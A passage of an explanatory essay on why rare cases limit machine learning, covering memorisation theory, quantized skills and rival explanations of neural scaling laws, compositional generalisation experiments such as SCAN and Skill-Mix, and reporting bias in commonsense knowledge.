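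Hutter's examples arrive at random, so the common categories take up most of the data. Novikov notes that the error can fall exponentially if someone selects the examples so that each one removes a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty. In the lookup model, a teacher with a complete list of 50,000 categories could cover them all in 50,000 examples by showing each one once, whereas 50,000 random examples leave an error of 17%. A company that builds self-driving cars can do something similar by staging encounters with unicyclists. But it can only stage rare cases that someone has thought of, and the rest appear in its data only as often as they occur on the road.

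### Why single examples are worth memorising

Designers of learning systems have traditionally tried to stop them from memorising examples, because a system that memorises may miss the pattern behind them. Feldman proved that when the data have a long tail, preventing memorisation makes a system less accurate on new examples.

In Feldman's definition, a system has memorised the label of an example if it gives the right label after training on the full dataset but probably would not have done so without that example. The theorem concerns categories that appear exactly once in the training data. In its simplest form it states:

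error above the best achievable ≥ τ × (expected number of single examples that the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a category that appears exactly once in the sample. The learner cannot tell from a single example whether its category is rare but useful or a useless outlier, so the value of fitting any such example is τ.

This explains the loss of about 7 percentage points in Feldman's example of 50,000 categories and 50,000 examples. There τ is at least about 0.47/50,000, or 1 in 106,000, which is roughly five times the frequency of the rarest category. About 8,500 of the examples (17%) are the only ones of their category, and multiplying 8,500 by τ gives a loss of 8 points. The calculation assumes ten equally common labels, so a learner that ignores these single examples can still guess right one time in ten, which reduces the loss to about 7 points. The best possible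 learner has an error of about 15%, all of it on categories it has never seen. Not fitting the single examples raises the error to about 22%.

The result depends on the data having a long tail. If there were 1,000 equally common categories, each would have about 50 of the 50,000 examples, and an example unlike all the others would almost certainly be a mistake. Feldman shows that the loss from ignoring single examples is significant only if categories with frequencies around 1/P make up a significant share of the data. With a long tail, the learner does best to accept the label on a single example as long as that label is more likely to be right than any alternative, even though some of the labels it memorises will be wrong.

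One practical consequence is that protecting privacy can lower accuracy. Differential privacy is a training method that strictly limits how much any single example can affect the model, so that nobody can recover a person's data from it. A model trained this way can't memorise individual labels. Feldman cites earlier experiments in which differential privacy lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Other researchers found that the loss was larger for groups with fewer examples in the data, as the theorem would suggest.

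Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the pictures, and for each picture compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't. This avoided retraining a network many times without each picture, which would take millions of runs even for a collection of 50,000. For about 32% of the training pictures, training on the picture raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these from the training set lowered accuracy on new pictures by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

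They also found 1,641 pairs in which one memorised training picture noticeably improves accuracy on one test picture of the same class. The pairs involved 1,462 test pictures, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended noticeably on only one training picture. This supports the mechanism, but the measured effect is smaller than the 7 points in the calculation, partly because the search counted only pairs with a strong effect. Memorisation mattered much less for handwritten digits, which vary little and have many examples per class. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) repeated the removal experiment on three language tasks, and again removing the most memorised examples did markedly more damage than removing examples at random.

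### Skills learned one at a time

A lookup table fails completely on anything new, so it is a poor model of a neural network. Hutter calls it "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model". In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues keep the mathematics but replace the stored examples with skills.

They started from two observations about language models. One is that the average loss falls smoothly as researchers add data or parameters, often close to a power law. The loss is a penalty for each token, and it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The other is that particular abilities sometimes appear quite suddenly in larger models. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the smooth curve is an average over many sudden gains. They call each indivisible skill or piece of knowledge a quantum (plural quanta), such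 as continuing a numbered list or recalling one fact. Their model rests on three assumptions:

1. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and its performance depends on which quanta it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and training adds them in that order.
3. The frequency with which prediction calls for the quantum at rank k is proportional to k^−(1+a).

If every quantum is equally helpful whenever it is needed, the most useful quanta are those needed most often. Suppose a network needs 100 relevant examples to learn any quantum. With P examples, it will learn the quanta whose frequency is above 100/P. This is Hutter's boundary with 100/P in place of 1/P, so the exponent is again a/(1+a). Reaching any given level of error takes 100 times as much data as it would if one example were enough, but halving the error still takes 4 times the data for a = 1 and about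 2,000 times for a = 0.1. The slowdown is therefore the same whether a system needs one example of each category or many, provided it needs about the same number for all of them.

The model also covers network size. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with twice the parameters can hold twice as many quanta. The loss above its floor then falls as the number of parameters to the power −a. For a = 0.1, halving this excess loss would take about 1,000 times as many parameters.

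#### The experiment with 500 subtasks

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to check that real networks can behave this way. Each input is a string of 600 zeros and ones. Exactly one of the first 500 digits is a 1, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must do. Each subtask uses three fixed, randomly chosen positions among the last 100 digits, and the answer is whether the sum of those three digits is odd or even. The network must learn the positions from examples. The frequency of the kth most common subtask is proportional to k^−1.4, so the most common one appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

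Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on between 10,000 and 5 million examples. The average loss fell roughly as a power law with the predicted exponent, 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. But the loss on each subtask stayed flat until the training set reached a certain size, then dropped sharply. These drops came roughly in order of frequency, from the most to the least frequent subtask. The same pattern appeared, with more noise, when they varied the size of the network instead.

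The experiment shows that abrupt learning of separate skills can add up to a smooth power law. But its design nearly guarantees that the skills are separate and learned abruptly. Learning is abrupt because knowing two of the three digits doesn't help predict whether their sum is odd. The skills are separate because the positions are random, so solving one subtask doesn't reveal the positions for another.

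#### Evidence from language models

The pattern is less clear in real language. Michaud and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on about 10 million tokens of text. For some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at a particular model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They interpret this as a sign that predicting most tokens draws on several quanta at once, but acknowledge that learning could instead be gradual, with no underlying quanta.

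Michaud and colleagues then tried to find the quanta. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and with confidence, they calculated how training on each token would adjust the model's parameters, and grouped tokens with similar adjustments. Many of the groups made sense. In one, the model was continuing a sequence of numbers. If the theory holds, the sizes of the groups should fall with rank as a power law, and how loss depends on model size implies a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory, but also with quite different values of a. The method also covered only what a small model had already mastered, which is mostly the head of the distribution. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the quanta found in this way often don't correspond to skills a person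 can interpret.

Newer support comes from models trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens. The Chinchilla law, a standard formula for predicting loss, has separate terms for model size and data, which implies that a shortage of data should hurt small and large models equally. In the experiments, the shortage hurt large models more. A formula based on the idea of quanta, in which a model's size and its data both limit how many skills it learns, fit the results much better. A large model has room for skills that the limited text rarely or never requires, and repeating the text adds no new examples of them. The fit is indirect evidence because Xu and colleagues did not identify any individual skills.

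### Other routes to the same curve

The power-law curves of real systems are not proof of a long tail of categories. Novikov explains that a power law also results from averaging many exponential curves with different speeds, whether the speeds differ between learners or between components of the error within one network. A long tail and these two kinds of averaging can all produce the same curve with the same exponent, and Novikov considers it practically impossible to tell them apart by measuring the curve.

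A rival theory predicts the exponent without counting categories. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that a language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Longer context helps, but less and less. If the model can use n earlier tokens, the uncertainty that further context could still remove is proportional to n^−γ, where γ is a number they estimate for each collection of texts.

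To make use of a token n places back, the model must be able to detect that it has some bearing on the next one. The correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, in proportion to n^−β. Random fluctuations in a corpus of P tokens are of the order of 1/√P and drown out any weaker correlation. The longest usable context is therefore the n at which n^−β equals P^(−1/2), which gives n = P^(1/(2β)). Putting this into n^−γ gives the learning curve:

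removable loss is proportional to P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β for two text collections, then trained transformers on each from scratch. For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and β is 0.94, so the predicted exponent is 0.141. The measured learning curves agreed with both predictions within the margins of error over most of the range tested. With these exponents, halving the removable loss would take about 40 times as much data for the stories and about 140 times as much for Wikipedia.

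On this account, progress slows because more distant words carry weaker information, not because each new skill is rarer than the last. The value of γ comes from the losses of trained models rather than from the text alone, although several kinds of model gave consistent values. The usable context in the experiments was also only a few tens of tokens, and nobody knows whether the theory holds for models that train on trillions of tokens. Still, the theory is a serious competitor to that of Michaud and colleagues, because it predicts the exponent from separate measurements, whereas they could only check that a very uncertain slope was compatible with their exponent. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) presents a related theory for data built from rules.

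Power-law curves can arise even from data with no power laws in it. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) generated a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. They trained transformers to predict the next step in random walks through this network, where each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour. All the points have similar numbers of links, so none is much rarer in the walks than the rest. The transformers still improved as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75, and an exponential curve fitted far worse.

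Ordinary sampling error is probably the explanation. A program that only counted how often each step occurs would have an excess loss proportional to 1/P, because probability estimates improve gradually even when every category is common. Hutter's lookup learner avoids this kind of error because it learns everything about a category from one example.

With an exponent of 0.75, though, 2.5 times the data halves the removable loss, which is hardly the slowdown in step 4. Estimates for real text vary widely. Barkeshli and colleagues report an exponent near 0.5 for small transformers trained on web pages, compared with the 0.14 and 0.19 reported by Cagnetta and colleagues. Part of the difference is that Barkeshli and colleagues hold model size fixed and subtract the loss that a model of that size cannot remove. They warn that fits that leave out the irreducible loss can underestimate an exponent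 by more than a factor of two. This greatly affects forecasts, because with an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.1, halving the error takes 32 times as much data instead of about 1,000 times as much.

### What a good average can hide

In Hutter's model, a learner can have a low average error and still fail on many categories. With 50,000 categories, frequency proportional to 1/rank, and 100,000 examples, the learner gets 88% of ordinary instances right but has never seen 61% of the categories, so it would score only 39% on a benchmark with one instance of each category. After a million examples, it gets 99.4% of ordinary instances right but still fails every time on about 2,600 categories.

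An ordinary test would be unlikely to reveal which rare cases a system gets wrong. If a system fails on one instance in 1,000, a random test of 100 instances has about a 90% chance of containing no failures. Even a test large enough to contain several failures would probably include only one instance of each kind of case that the system failed on, so the developers couldn't easily tell whether a failure came from a gap in the system's knowledge or was an isolated slip.

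A language model's average loss is also hard to interpret. Michaud and colleagues found that losses close to zero are by far the most common, so the average depends mainly on a minority of tokens with a loss of about 5 to 10 bits. A loss in that range means the model gave the correct token a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000. The average could fall because the model handles rare situations better, but also because it guesses names or punctuation better. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* notes that average loss does not directly track performance on practical tasks, and that it is unclear what a model is learning as the loss falls.

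### The assumption that categories share nothing

Hutter's lookup learner, Feldman's basic model, the quantization model and Novikov's model all assume that an example of one category teaches the learner nothing about any other. Hutter's learner has no information about a category until it sees an example. Feldman assumes that for many categories the learner can't predict the label without an example. Michaud and colleagues treat skills, which they call quanta, as independent, though they suggest that a hierarchy in which some skills build on others might be more realistic. Novikov states that the model leaves out both transfer of skills and generalisation.

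The assumption is close to the truth for unrelated facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, but clearly too strong for much of common sense. A waiter who knows not to serve wine with a dead fly in it doesn't need to be taught separately not to serve wine with a dead cockroach in it. For systems that generalise in this way, the formulas overestimate the error on rare categories, perhaps by a wide margin.

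Hutter suggests extending the formula to a learner that does generalise by dividing all possible inputs into cells, each containing only cases similar enough to share one answer, and treating each cell as a category. "A dead insect in a drink" would then be one fairly common cell instead of a long list of rare ones. But the formula carries over only if the cells are fixed in advance. Hutter thinks it more plausible that the grouping depends on the amount of data, in which case the learning curve could have a different shape. For example, a learner may distinguish flies from cockroaches after seeing a few spoiled drinks, but recognise contamination in general after seeing thousands.

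Memorising and generalising can also work together. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's theory, arguing that a system that has memorised rare examples can use what it learned from them to handle combinations it has never seen. One example of a rare category would then help with other categories too, which the lookup model rules out.

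## Rare combinations of common parts

An English speaker who has never come across the phrase "moldy blueberry soda" knows what each of its words means and has heard thousands of phrases built the same way. The whole phrase is rare, but its words and the way they are combined are common. This is a serious objection to step 3 of the long-tail argument, the premise that a system handles a category only after it has had enough examples of it. Step 3 implies that such a system will always fail on new phrases if every phrase is its own category, but much of the tail disappears if the categories are words and patterns for combining them.

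Compositional generalisation means handling a new combination correctly because one knows its parts and the rules for combining them. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a peacock eating rice. Someone who has never seen this can picture it by thinking of a chicken eating rice. A hundred animals and a hundred foods make 10,000 pairs, many of which hardly ever occur, but a system that generalised in this way would need to learn only how each animal eats and what each food is like, about 200 things in all, plus how they fit together.

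The analogy works only for someone who picks the relevant similarity. A peacock has a beak like a chicken's and a tail shaped like a fan, but only the beak matters for eating rice.

### The pin and the carrot

Davis and Marcus treat this difficulty as their fifth obstacle, deciding how general a piece of knowledge should be. Sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot, not in the pin. An automated reasoner is unlikely to have a stored fact about pins and carrots, so it needs a more general rule about sticking sharp objects into other objects. They ask whether that rule should also cover sticking nails into wood, staples into paper, a spade into the ground, a finger through a knitted mitten, or a pin into water.

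Suppose the rule is that a sharp object pushed into a softer one leaves a hole. This works for the nail, the staple and the spade. It doesn't cover the finger, which isn't sharp but can get through a mitten by spreading the stitches, and it fails for water, which fills the hole immediately. A separate rule for each pair of tool and material would avoid these problems but bring back the long tail, because most pairs seldom occur. Adding a condition, such as "if the material keeps its shape", handles water, but the system then needs information about which materials keep their shape, and some, like dough and wet sand, do so only partly.

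Davis and Marcus argue in a footnote that comparing each new case with similar old ones, instead of using rules, only changes the problem, because someone must then decide which features to compare. In a neural network, training determines the features, so it matters how many examples the network needs to find useful ones. This number can be calculated for sufficiently simple data.

### Data made by layers of rules

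*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced a model for this purpose. Francesco Cagnetta, Hyunmo Kang and Matthieu Wyart added rare rules to it in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*.

The data resemble sentences from a toy grammar. A program picks one of 25 labels and replaces it with a pair of symbols. It then replaces each of those symbols with another pair, and does the same once more, which produces a string of eight symbols. Each layer has 25 different symbols, and each symbol has 25 replacement rules, from which the program picks at random. Two different symbols never produce the same pair, so each string has exactly one correct label. The learner must work out the label from the string after seeing labeled examples, but it never sees the rules or the symbols in between.

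Each string starts from one of 25 labels and is built by seven replacements (one, then two, then four), each with 25 options, so there are 25 × 25⁷ = 25⁸ possible strings, or about 153 billion. Hutter's lookup learner, which only stores the examples it has seen, would still fail on 37% of new strings after 153 billion examples. Yet only 1,875 rules, 625 for each of the three layers, determine all the answers.

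Swapping one of the 25 pairs made from the same hidden symbol for another never changes the label, so all 25 occur equally often with any given label. A better learner can detect this, put the pairs in one group, and replace each pair in the string with the name of its group. This halves the string's length, and the learner can repeat the procedure on the next layer.

In a small sample, chance variation hides these regularities. Let v be the number of symbols, m the number of rules per symbol, L the number of layers and P the number of examples. The differences between groups have a variance of about 1/(v³m^(L+1)), and the variance due to chance is about 1/(v²mP). The two are equal when:

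P = v × m^L = 25 × 25³ = 390,625

According to the formula, about 390,000 examples, fewer than three in every million possible strings, are enough to learn rules that give the answer for all of them. Experiments with deep (many-layered) networks confirmed that the amount of data needed grows in this way, although the 2025 experiment with 25 symbols and 25 rules used two layers of rules rather than three.

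Compositional structure reduces the number of training examples needed only if the learner can build the intermediate groups of parts. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* reports that two-layer networks learned compositional tasks only when they trained on a significant fraction of all possible inputs. Deep networks did no better if their training kept them from forming new features.

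### When some of the rules are rare

So far, all the rules have been equally common. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart next let the rules in one layer follow Zipf's law, so that a symbol uses its kth most common rule with a frequency f proportional to k^−(1+a). If this is the bottom layer, the number of examples needed to learn a rule is:

v × m^(L−1) / f = 15,625 / f

With a = 1, each symbol in that layer uses its most common rule 62% of the time and its rarest about 0.1% of the time. The most common rules then take about 25,000 examples to learn, and the rarest about 15.7 million.

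After 390,625 examples, which were enough to learn every rule when the rules were equally common, the learner has now learned only the three most common rules for each symbol. Those rules cover 85% of the pairs in the data, but the learner must recognise all four pairs in a string, so it succeeds on only 0.85⁴, or about 52%, of strings. Step 6 of the long-tail argument, that a little commonsense knowledge helps little, needed a similar assumption that success requires several pieces of knowledge at once.

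With a long enough list of rules, the classification error eventually falls as P^(−a/(1+a)), as in Hutter's formula. The exponent here describes how quickly the learner acquires rare rules, whereas in Hutter's formula it described how quickly a learner encounters new cases. Nearly every test string is new to the learner.

When the task is instead to predict the last symbol of a string from the others, as a language model does, the exponent no longer depends on a. One experiment used 32 symbols with 8 rules each. According to the theory, each further layer then takes 8², or 64, times as much data to learn and cuts the removable loss to a quarter, so the loss falls as P^(−1/3). Transformers trained on such data followed this curve both when the rules were equally common and when each symbol in the bottom layer used only one rule. Rare rules still need more data, but they affect the details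 of the curve, not its overall slope. The slope depends on how fast the network learns to use more distant symbols.

Cagnetta and colleagues later proposed the same mechanism for real text. On TinyStories, they found that the loss for predictions from up to 12 earlier tokens approached its floor faster than the overall loss did, which suggests that models learn short-range combinations fairly quickly.

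Rare combinations of common rules are easier to learn than rare rules, which "cannot be deduced from more frequent rules", according to Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart. For example, a full glass bottle of water may crack in the freezer. Someone who knows only the more common pattern, that things shrink as they get colder, would expect the opposite, so they have to hear about the exception or find a broken bottle.

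The model has a fixed structure in which the meaning of a part never depends on its neighbours. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart acknowledge that real data can violate this, and everyday combinations often do. Chocolate and teapots are both common, but anyone asked about a chocolate teapot has to realise that hot tea would melt it, which neither word implies by itself.

### Learning to "jump twice"

Doubts about whether neural networks can recombine what they have learned are older than the long-tail argument. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such networks lack the systematic ability that lets anyone who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" also understand "jump twice". Marcus was among those who later developed the criticism. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned it into a test called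 SCAN, in which networks translate short commands into sequences of actions, so that "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump. A vocabulary of 13 words gives 20,910 commands.

They trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and were then the standard design for translation. The table gives the best accuracy on commands left out of training.

| Commands left out of training | Accuracy on them |
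|---|---|
| A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All that require more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The networks did very well when only individual combinations were missing from training. Training on 4% of the commands gave about 93% accuracy on the rest. But when the networks had seen "jump" only on its own, they failed almost completely on commands that combined it with other words, even though "jump" made up about 10% of the training examples and the other verbs appeared in every kind of combination. "Turn left" was much easier because many other commands, such as "walk left", also require a left turn, so the networks had seen that action in many contexts.

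A part therefore has to appear in varied combinations as well as often. After training on 8 different combinations with "jump", the network got 38% of the others right, and after training on 32 it got 88%. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar effect in image generators. For the same number of training images, a wider variety of combinations helped more than extra images of the same ones.

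Some of the networks' mistakes were very unlike a person's. One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but got "jump right and turn left" wrong. Lake and Baroni also tested English–French translation with an invented adjective, "daxy". After 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy", the network correctly translated only one of eight simple new sentences containing the word, compared with all eight for "tired". A reply, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argued that even a good score on SCAN would not necessarily show strong generalisation.

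Five years later, the same researchers largely solved the "jump" problem by changing the training method (Lake and Baroni, 2023, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*). They trained a transformer on a long series of small exercises. Each exercise gave the words new meanings, which the network had to infer from a few examples and then use in new combinations. On the "jump" test, the same kind of transformer had an error rate of 99.27% after ordinary training and 0.22% after the exercises.

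The researchers also compared the method with people. Twenty-five volunteers studied 14 examples in a made-up language, where "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times". They then responded to ten new instructions, and 80.7% of their answers were correct, compared with 82.4% of the network's answers when the researchers sampled them at random. People are evidently good at this task but not perfect, at least when both the words and the rules are unfamiliar.

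The training did not produce a general ability to recombine familiar parts. The error rate was still 100% on SCAN commands that required longer action sequences than any in training, and on three tests with new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new exercise is the same type as those the network has practised.

### Combining named skills and familiar objects

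*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested large language models on open-ended writing by asking them for a short text on a given topic that illustrates several named skills. One task was to write at most two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". With 101 skills and 100 topics, there are almost eight billion ways to choose five skills and a topic, so a model can't rely on having read a suitable text for each.

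GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, got full marks on 94% of tasks that combined two skills, 52% with four and 29% with six. GPT-3.5 fell from 53% with two skills to 4% with five. These scores count the best of three attempts, and GPT-4 graded the texts. When a more lenient model graded them, GPT-4's score with five skills rose from 36% to 63%. The tasks aren't easy for people either, as the researchers needed more than seven minutes on average for one with four skills.

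Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of the combinations could have appeared in the training data. They set aside the 17 most common skills and used a public collection of web text to measure how often the others occur. By their estimate, at most 7% of the combinations of five skills and a topic would appear in that collection, and at most 0.1% of those with six skills. Under stricter marking, which gave no credit for a skill if the text named it, GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of such tasks with five skills and 8% of those with six. At least some of the combinations it produced were therefore probably new. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data.

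Under the stricter marking, removing the common skills cut GPT-4's score from 24% to 12% on five-skill tasks and from 19% to 8% on six-skill tasks. The lower scores fit the idea that rare parts are harder, but only about 40 of the 100 five-skill tasks would have contained no common skill, so the difference depends on a few texts. There was no such drop for four skills or fewer. GPT-4 is also far behind the models of late 2026, so its scores don't show what they can do.

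Pictures provide better evidence about rare parts, because researchers can search the training data. CLIP is a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models trained on 3 million to 400 million pictures. They looked for test captions whose objects had each appeared in the training data but never all together. These made up 17% to 44% of the test captions, depending on the training set.

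The models found the right picture for these captions about as often as for captions with familiar combinations. How often the individual objects had appeared in training predicted success. Wiedemer and colleagues averaged these frequencies using the geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of their product. If one object appears in a million training pictures and the other in 100, the average is 10,000. Adding 900 pictures of the rarer object raises this average as much as adding nine million pictures of the common one. Rare objects therefore limit performance most, as the layered-rules model would suggest.

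However, finding a picture that contains both a dog and a piano is an easy form of combination, because a model can check for each object separately without working out whether the dog is on the piano or under it. Wiedemer and colleagues warn that success may be harder to predict when a picture has several objects and the model has to work out which object has which property.

### When a combination is really new

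Results like these are hard to compare because researchers define "new" in different ways. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), for which researchers trained more than 5,000 vision models, notes that there is still no standard way to test compositional generalisation. In November 2026, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* how much the definition matters.

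In one set of tasks, a model applies a series of simple operations to a string of six letters. One operation sorts the letters alphabetically, and another keeps only the vowels. Applied to "copier", sorting and then keeping the vowels gives "eio", and so does keeping the vowels and then sorting. A model trained on the first series may therefore get the second one right without having learned to combine operations, because both series have the same overall effect.

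Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers on some series of operations and tested them on others. Some of the models learned to give only the final answer, and these often scored between 70% and 100% when the researchers split the series at random. The researchers then divided six-step series by overall effect. Accuracy was 70% when every test series had the same effect as a training series, and 4% when none did. In another experiment, each operation replaced letters according to its own random table, so that no two series had the same effect. The models that gave only final answers got every new series wrong, even those with two operations.

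Other models learned to write out the string after each operation. They remained almost perfect on new series of the same length, including those with random tables. Each step was a familiar operation on a new string, so the model no longer had to work out the effect of an unfamiliar series all at once. These models did worse when a series had a different length or included an operation in a position where it had rarely appeared in training. Many leading language models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which probably helps them with new combinations for a similar reason.

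A test on a larger language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, gave related results. The model had to predict the output of short computer programs, and further training helped much more when it included other programs that did the same job as the test programs. Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that this explains the whole difference, since real programs vary in many other ways.

This distinction also applies to commonsense reasoning. Wine with a dead wasp in it is new in form to a system that has learned about flies, but the conclusion is the same. The pin in water is new in function, because it calls for a different conclusion from the pin in the carrot even though the descriptions differ by one word. A benchmark full of unusual wording may therefore contain few cases that are new in function, and a high score on it would be weak evidence that a system can handle these harder cases.

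The form of feedback in training also affects how well models handle new combinations. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared models trained to imitate correct answers word by word with models rewarded based on their final output. The first group tended to overfit combinations that were frequent in training, while the second handled new combinations better, particularly complex ones.

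Mathematics suits such rewards because a program can check a formal proof. In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so they could not have copied the solutions from their training text. Everyday judgement may not improve in the same way, because no program can check whether a robot waiter has acted sensibly. Mathematicians also write down their axioms, whereas a robot waiter may need a fact that nobody has thought to state.

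## Everyday facts that texts leave out

Step 5 of the argument is the conjecture that commonsense knowledge itself has a long tail. Davis and Marcus support it with examples of things a robot would have to know but nobody has to explain to a human waiter or cleaner. If a party guest asks a robot waiter for wine and the robot sees that the glass it has picked up is broken or has a dead cockroach at the bottom, it should not simply pour the wine and hand it over. A cleaning robot that meets a cat should not run it over, sweep it up or put it away on a shelf.

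Davis and Marcus ask how often any text mentions that a waiter shouldn't serve a drink in a glass with a dead cockroach in it, and how often a robot waiter would need to know this. They expect both frequencies to be very low in this case, but a fact can be common by one measure and rare by the other.

| | Tasks often call for it | Tasks seldom call for it |
|---|---|---|
| Texts often state or imply it | People have eyes | People murder each other |
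| Texts seldom state it | Nobody can grab a thing that is out of reach | A glass with a dead cockroach in it is unfit for wine |

A household robot needs to know about eyes whenever it carries a fork past someone, and almost any collection of texts mentions eyes. The same texts contain plenty about murder, which the robot will hardly ever need to know about. People seldom write about how far an arm can reach, though this matters every time the robot extends its own. Facts of that kind may be few enough for engineers to write down, and a robot could learn some of them by trying to pick things up. Only the cockroach case is rare both in texts and in the robot's work, so neither reading nor practice is likely to supply many examples.

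How often a rare fact matters also depends on how many robots we count. Suppose one glass in a million has a dead insect in it. A robot that pours 200 drinks a day would encounter one about every 14 years, but a manufacturer with 10,000 such robots in service would have two cases a day.

### What the robot could work out for itself

As Davis and Marcus concede in their footnote, the robot could presumably infer the fact about the cockroach when it needed it. It might reason that a dead insect makes whatever it lies in dirty, that people don't want to drink from dirty things, that a guest who asks for wine wants to drink it, and that there are clean glasses in the cupboard. The robot would use these premises all the time, because they also apply to flies, soup bowls and muddy spoons. The cockroach case is then another rare combination of common parts. If all rare commonsense facts were like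 this, step 5 would be true of specific facts but would matter much less, because a robot with the general knowledge could do without them.

General rules do not cover the whole tail, however, because they have exceptions that do not follow from them. Some mezcal producers put a moth larva in the bottle on purpose, and a guest who had ordered that mezcal would be annoyed if the robot poured it away. A rubber cockroach at a Halloween party is a decoration. A learner has to see examples of such exceptions, as it does with the rare rules in Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart's artificial data.

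The robot may have many thousands of general facts, and while pouring wine it also has to retrieve the one about dirt without being asked.

Some general facts that AI systems need may be missing from texts because they are obvious, not because they are rare. For example, "People don't want to drink from dirty things" is relevant in every kitchen, but few people would ever write it down.

### What people don't bother to write

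Reporting bias is people's tendency to write down what is notable and leave out what is obvious, so texts misrepresent how the world usually is. Gordon and Van Durme demonstrated it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "blinked" 391,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". They also used Knext, a program that turns sentences into general statements. It produced about 935,000 statements that people may have eyes, but only 1,568 that they may have spleens.

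For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the counts with official figures. Dividing mentions by crashes shows how strong the distortion is.

| | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is only a rough guide because the web text also covers other years and countries. Even so, a program that measured danger by mentions would rank planes as riskier than motorcycles, although motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile.

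Gordon and Van Durme attribute the pattern to how people communicate. People leave out what their audience already knows or can infer, and they prefer interesting subjects. So writers mention that a man has one leg or that a pencil is blue, but not that a man has two legs or that a pencil is yellow. Unusual facts can also go unmentioned if they are trivial, like a scratch on someone's left arm. Some knowledge, such as that solid objects tend to keep their shape, may never appear in texts because people have it before they learn to talk.

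Reporting bias and the long tail are different problems. A dead cockroach in a wine glass is the kind of event that people report, perhaps in an angry restaurant review, so texts may well exaggerate how often it happens. The reviewer leaves out the rule that a waiter shouldn't serve such a glass, because every reader knows it. More text of the same kind would add examples of rare events but leave the proportions as distorted as before.

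Unstated rules can still leave traces in text. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. If a reviewer complains that the waiter saw the cockroach and served the wine anyway, "anyway" implies that the waiter should not have served it. A language model that learns to predict such sentences could pick up these expectations even if nobody states them.

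#### Captions without "left of"

Captions allow a more direct measurement, because the picture shows what the writer left out. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied the training data of vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. One dataset they examined was LAION-2B, about two billion captioned pictures from the web. They searched its captions for words that express position, number, negation or time, then checked samples by hand to see whether the words described the picture. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions described where one thing was relative to another, 0.1% mentioned something absent, 0.2% placed the scene before or after an event, and 1.7% gave a count. By comparison, 3.2% contained the word "black".

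People who caption images have little reason to write "a cat left of a dog" when "a cat and a dog" will do. Five CLIP models trained on such captions scored between 26% and 31% when they had to choose which of four captions gave the right position, hardly better than guessing. On negation they scored about 12%, half of what guessing would give, because they tended to ignore the word "not". They did much better at counting, which is also much more common in the captions.

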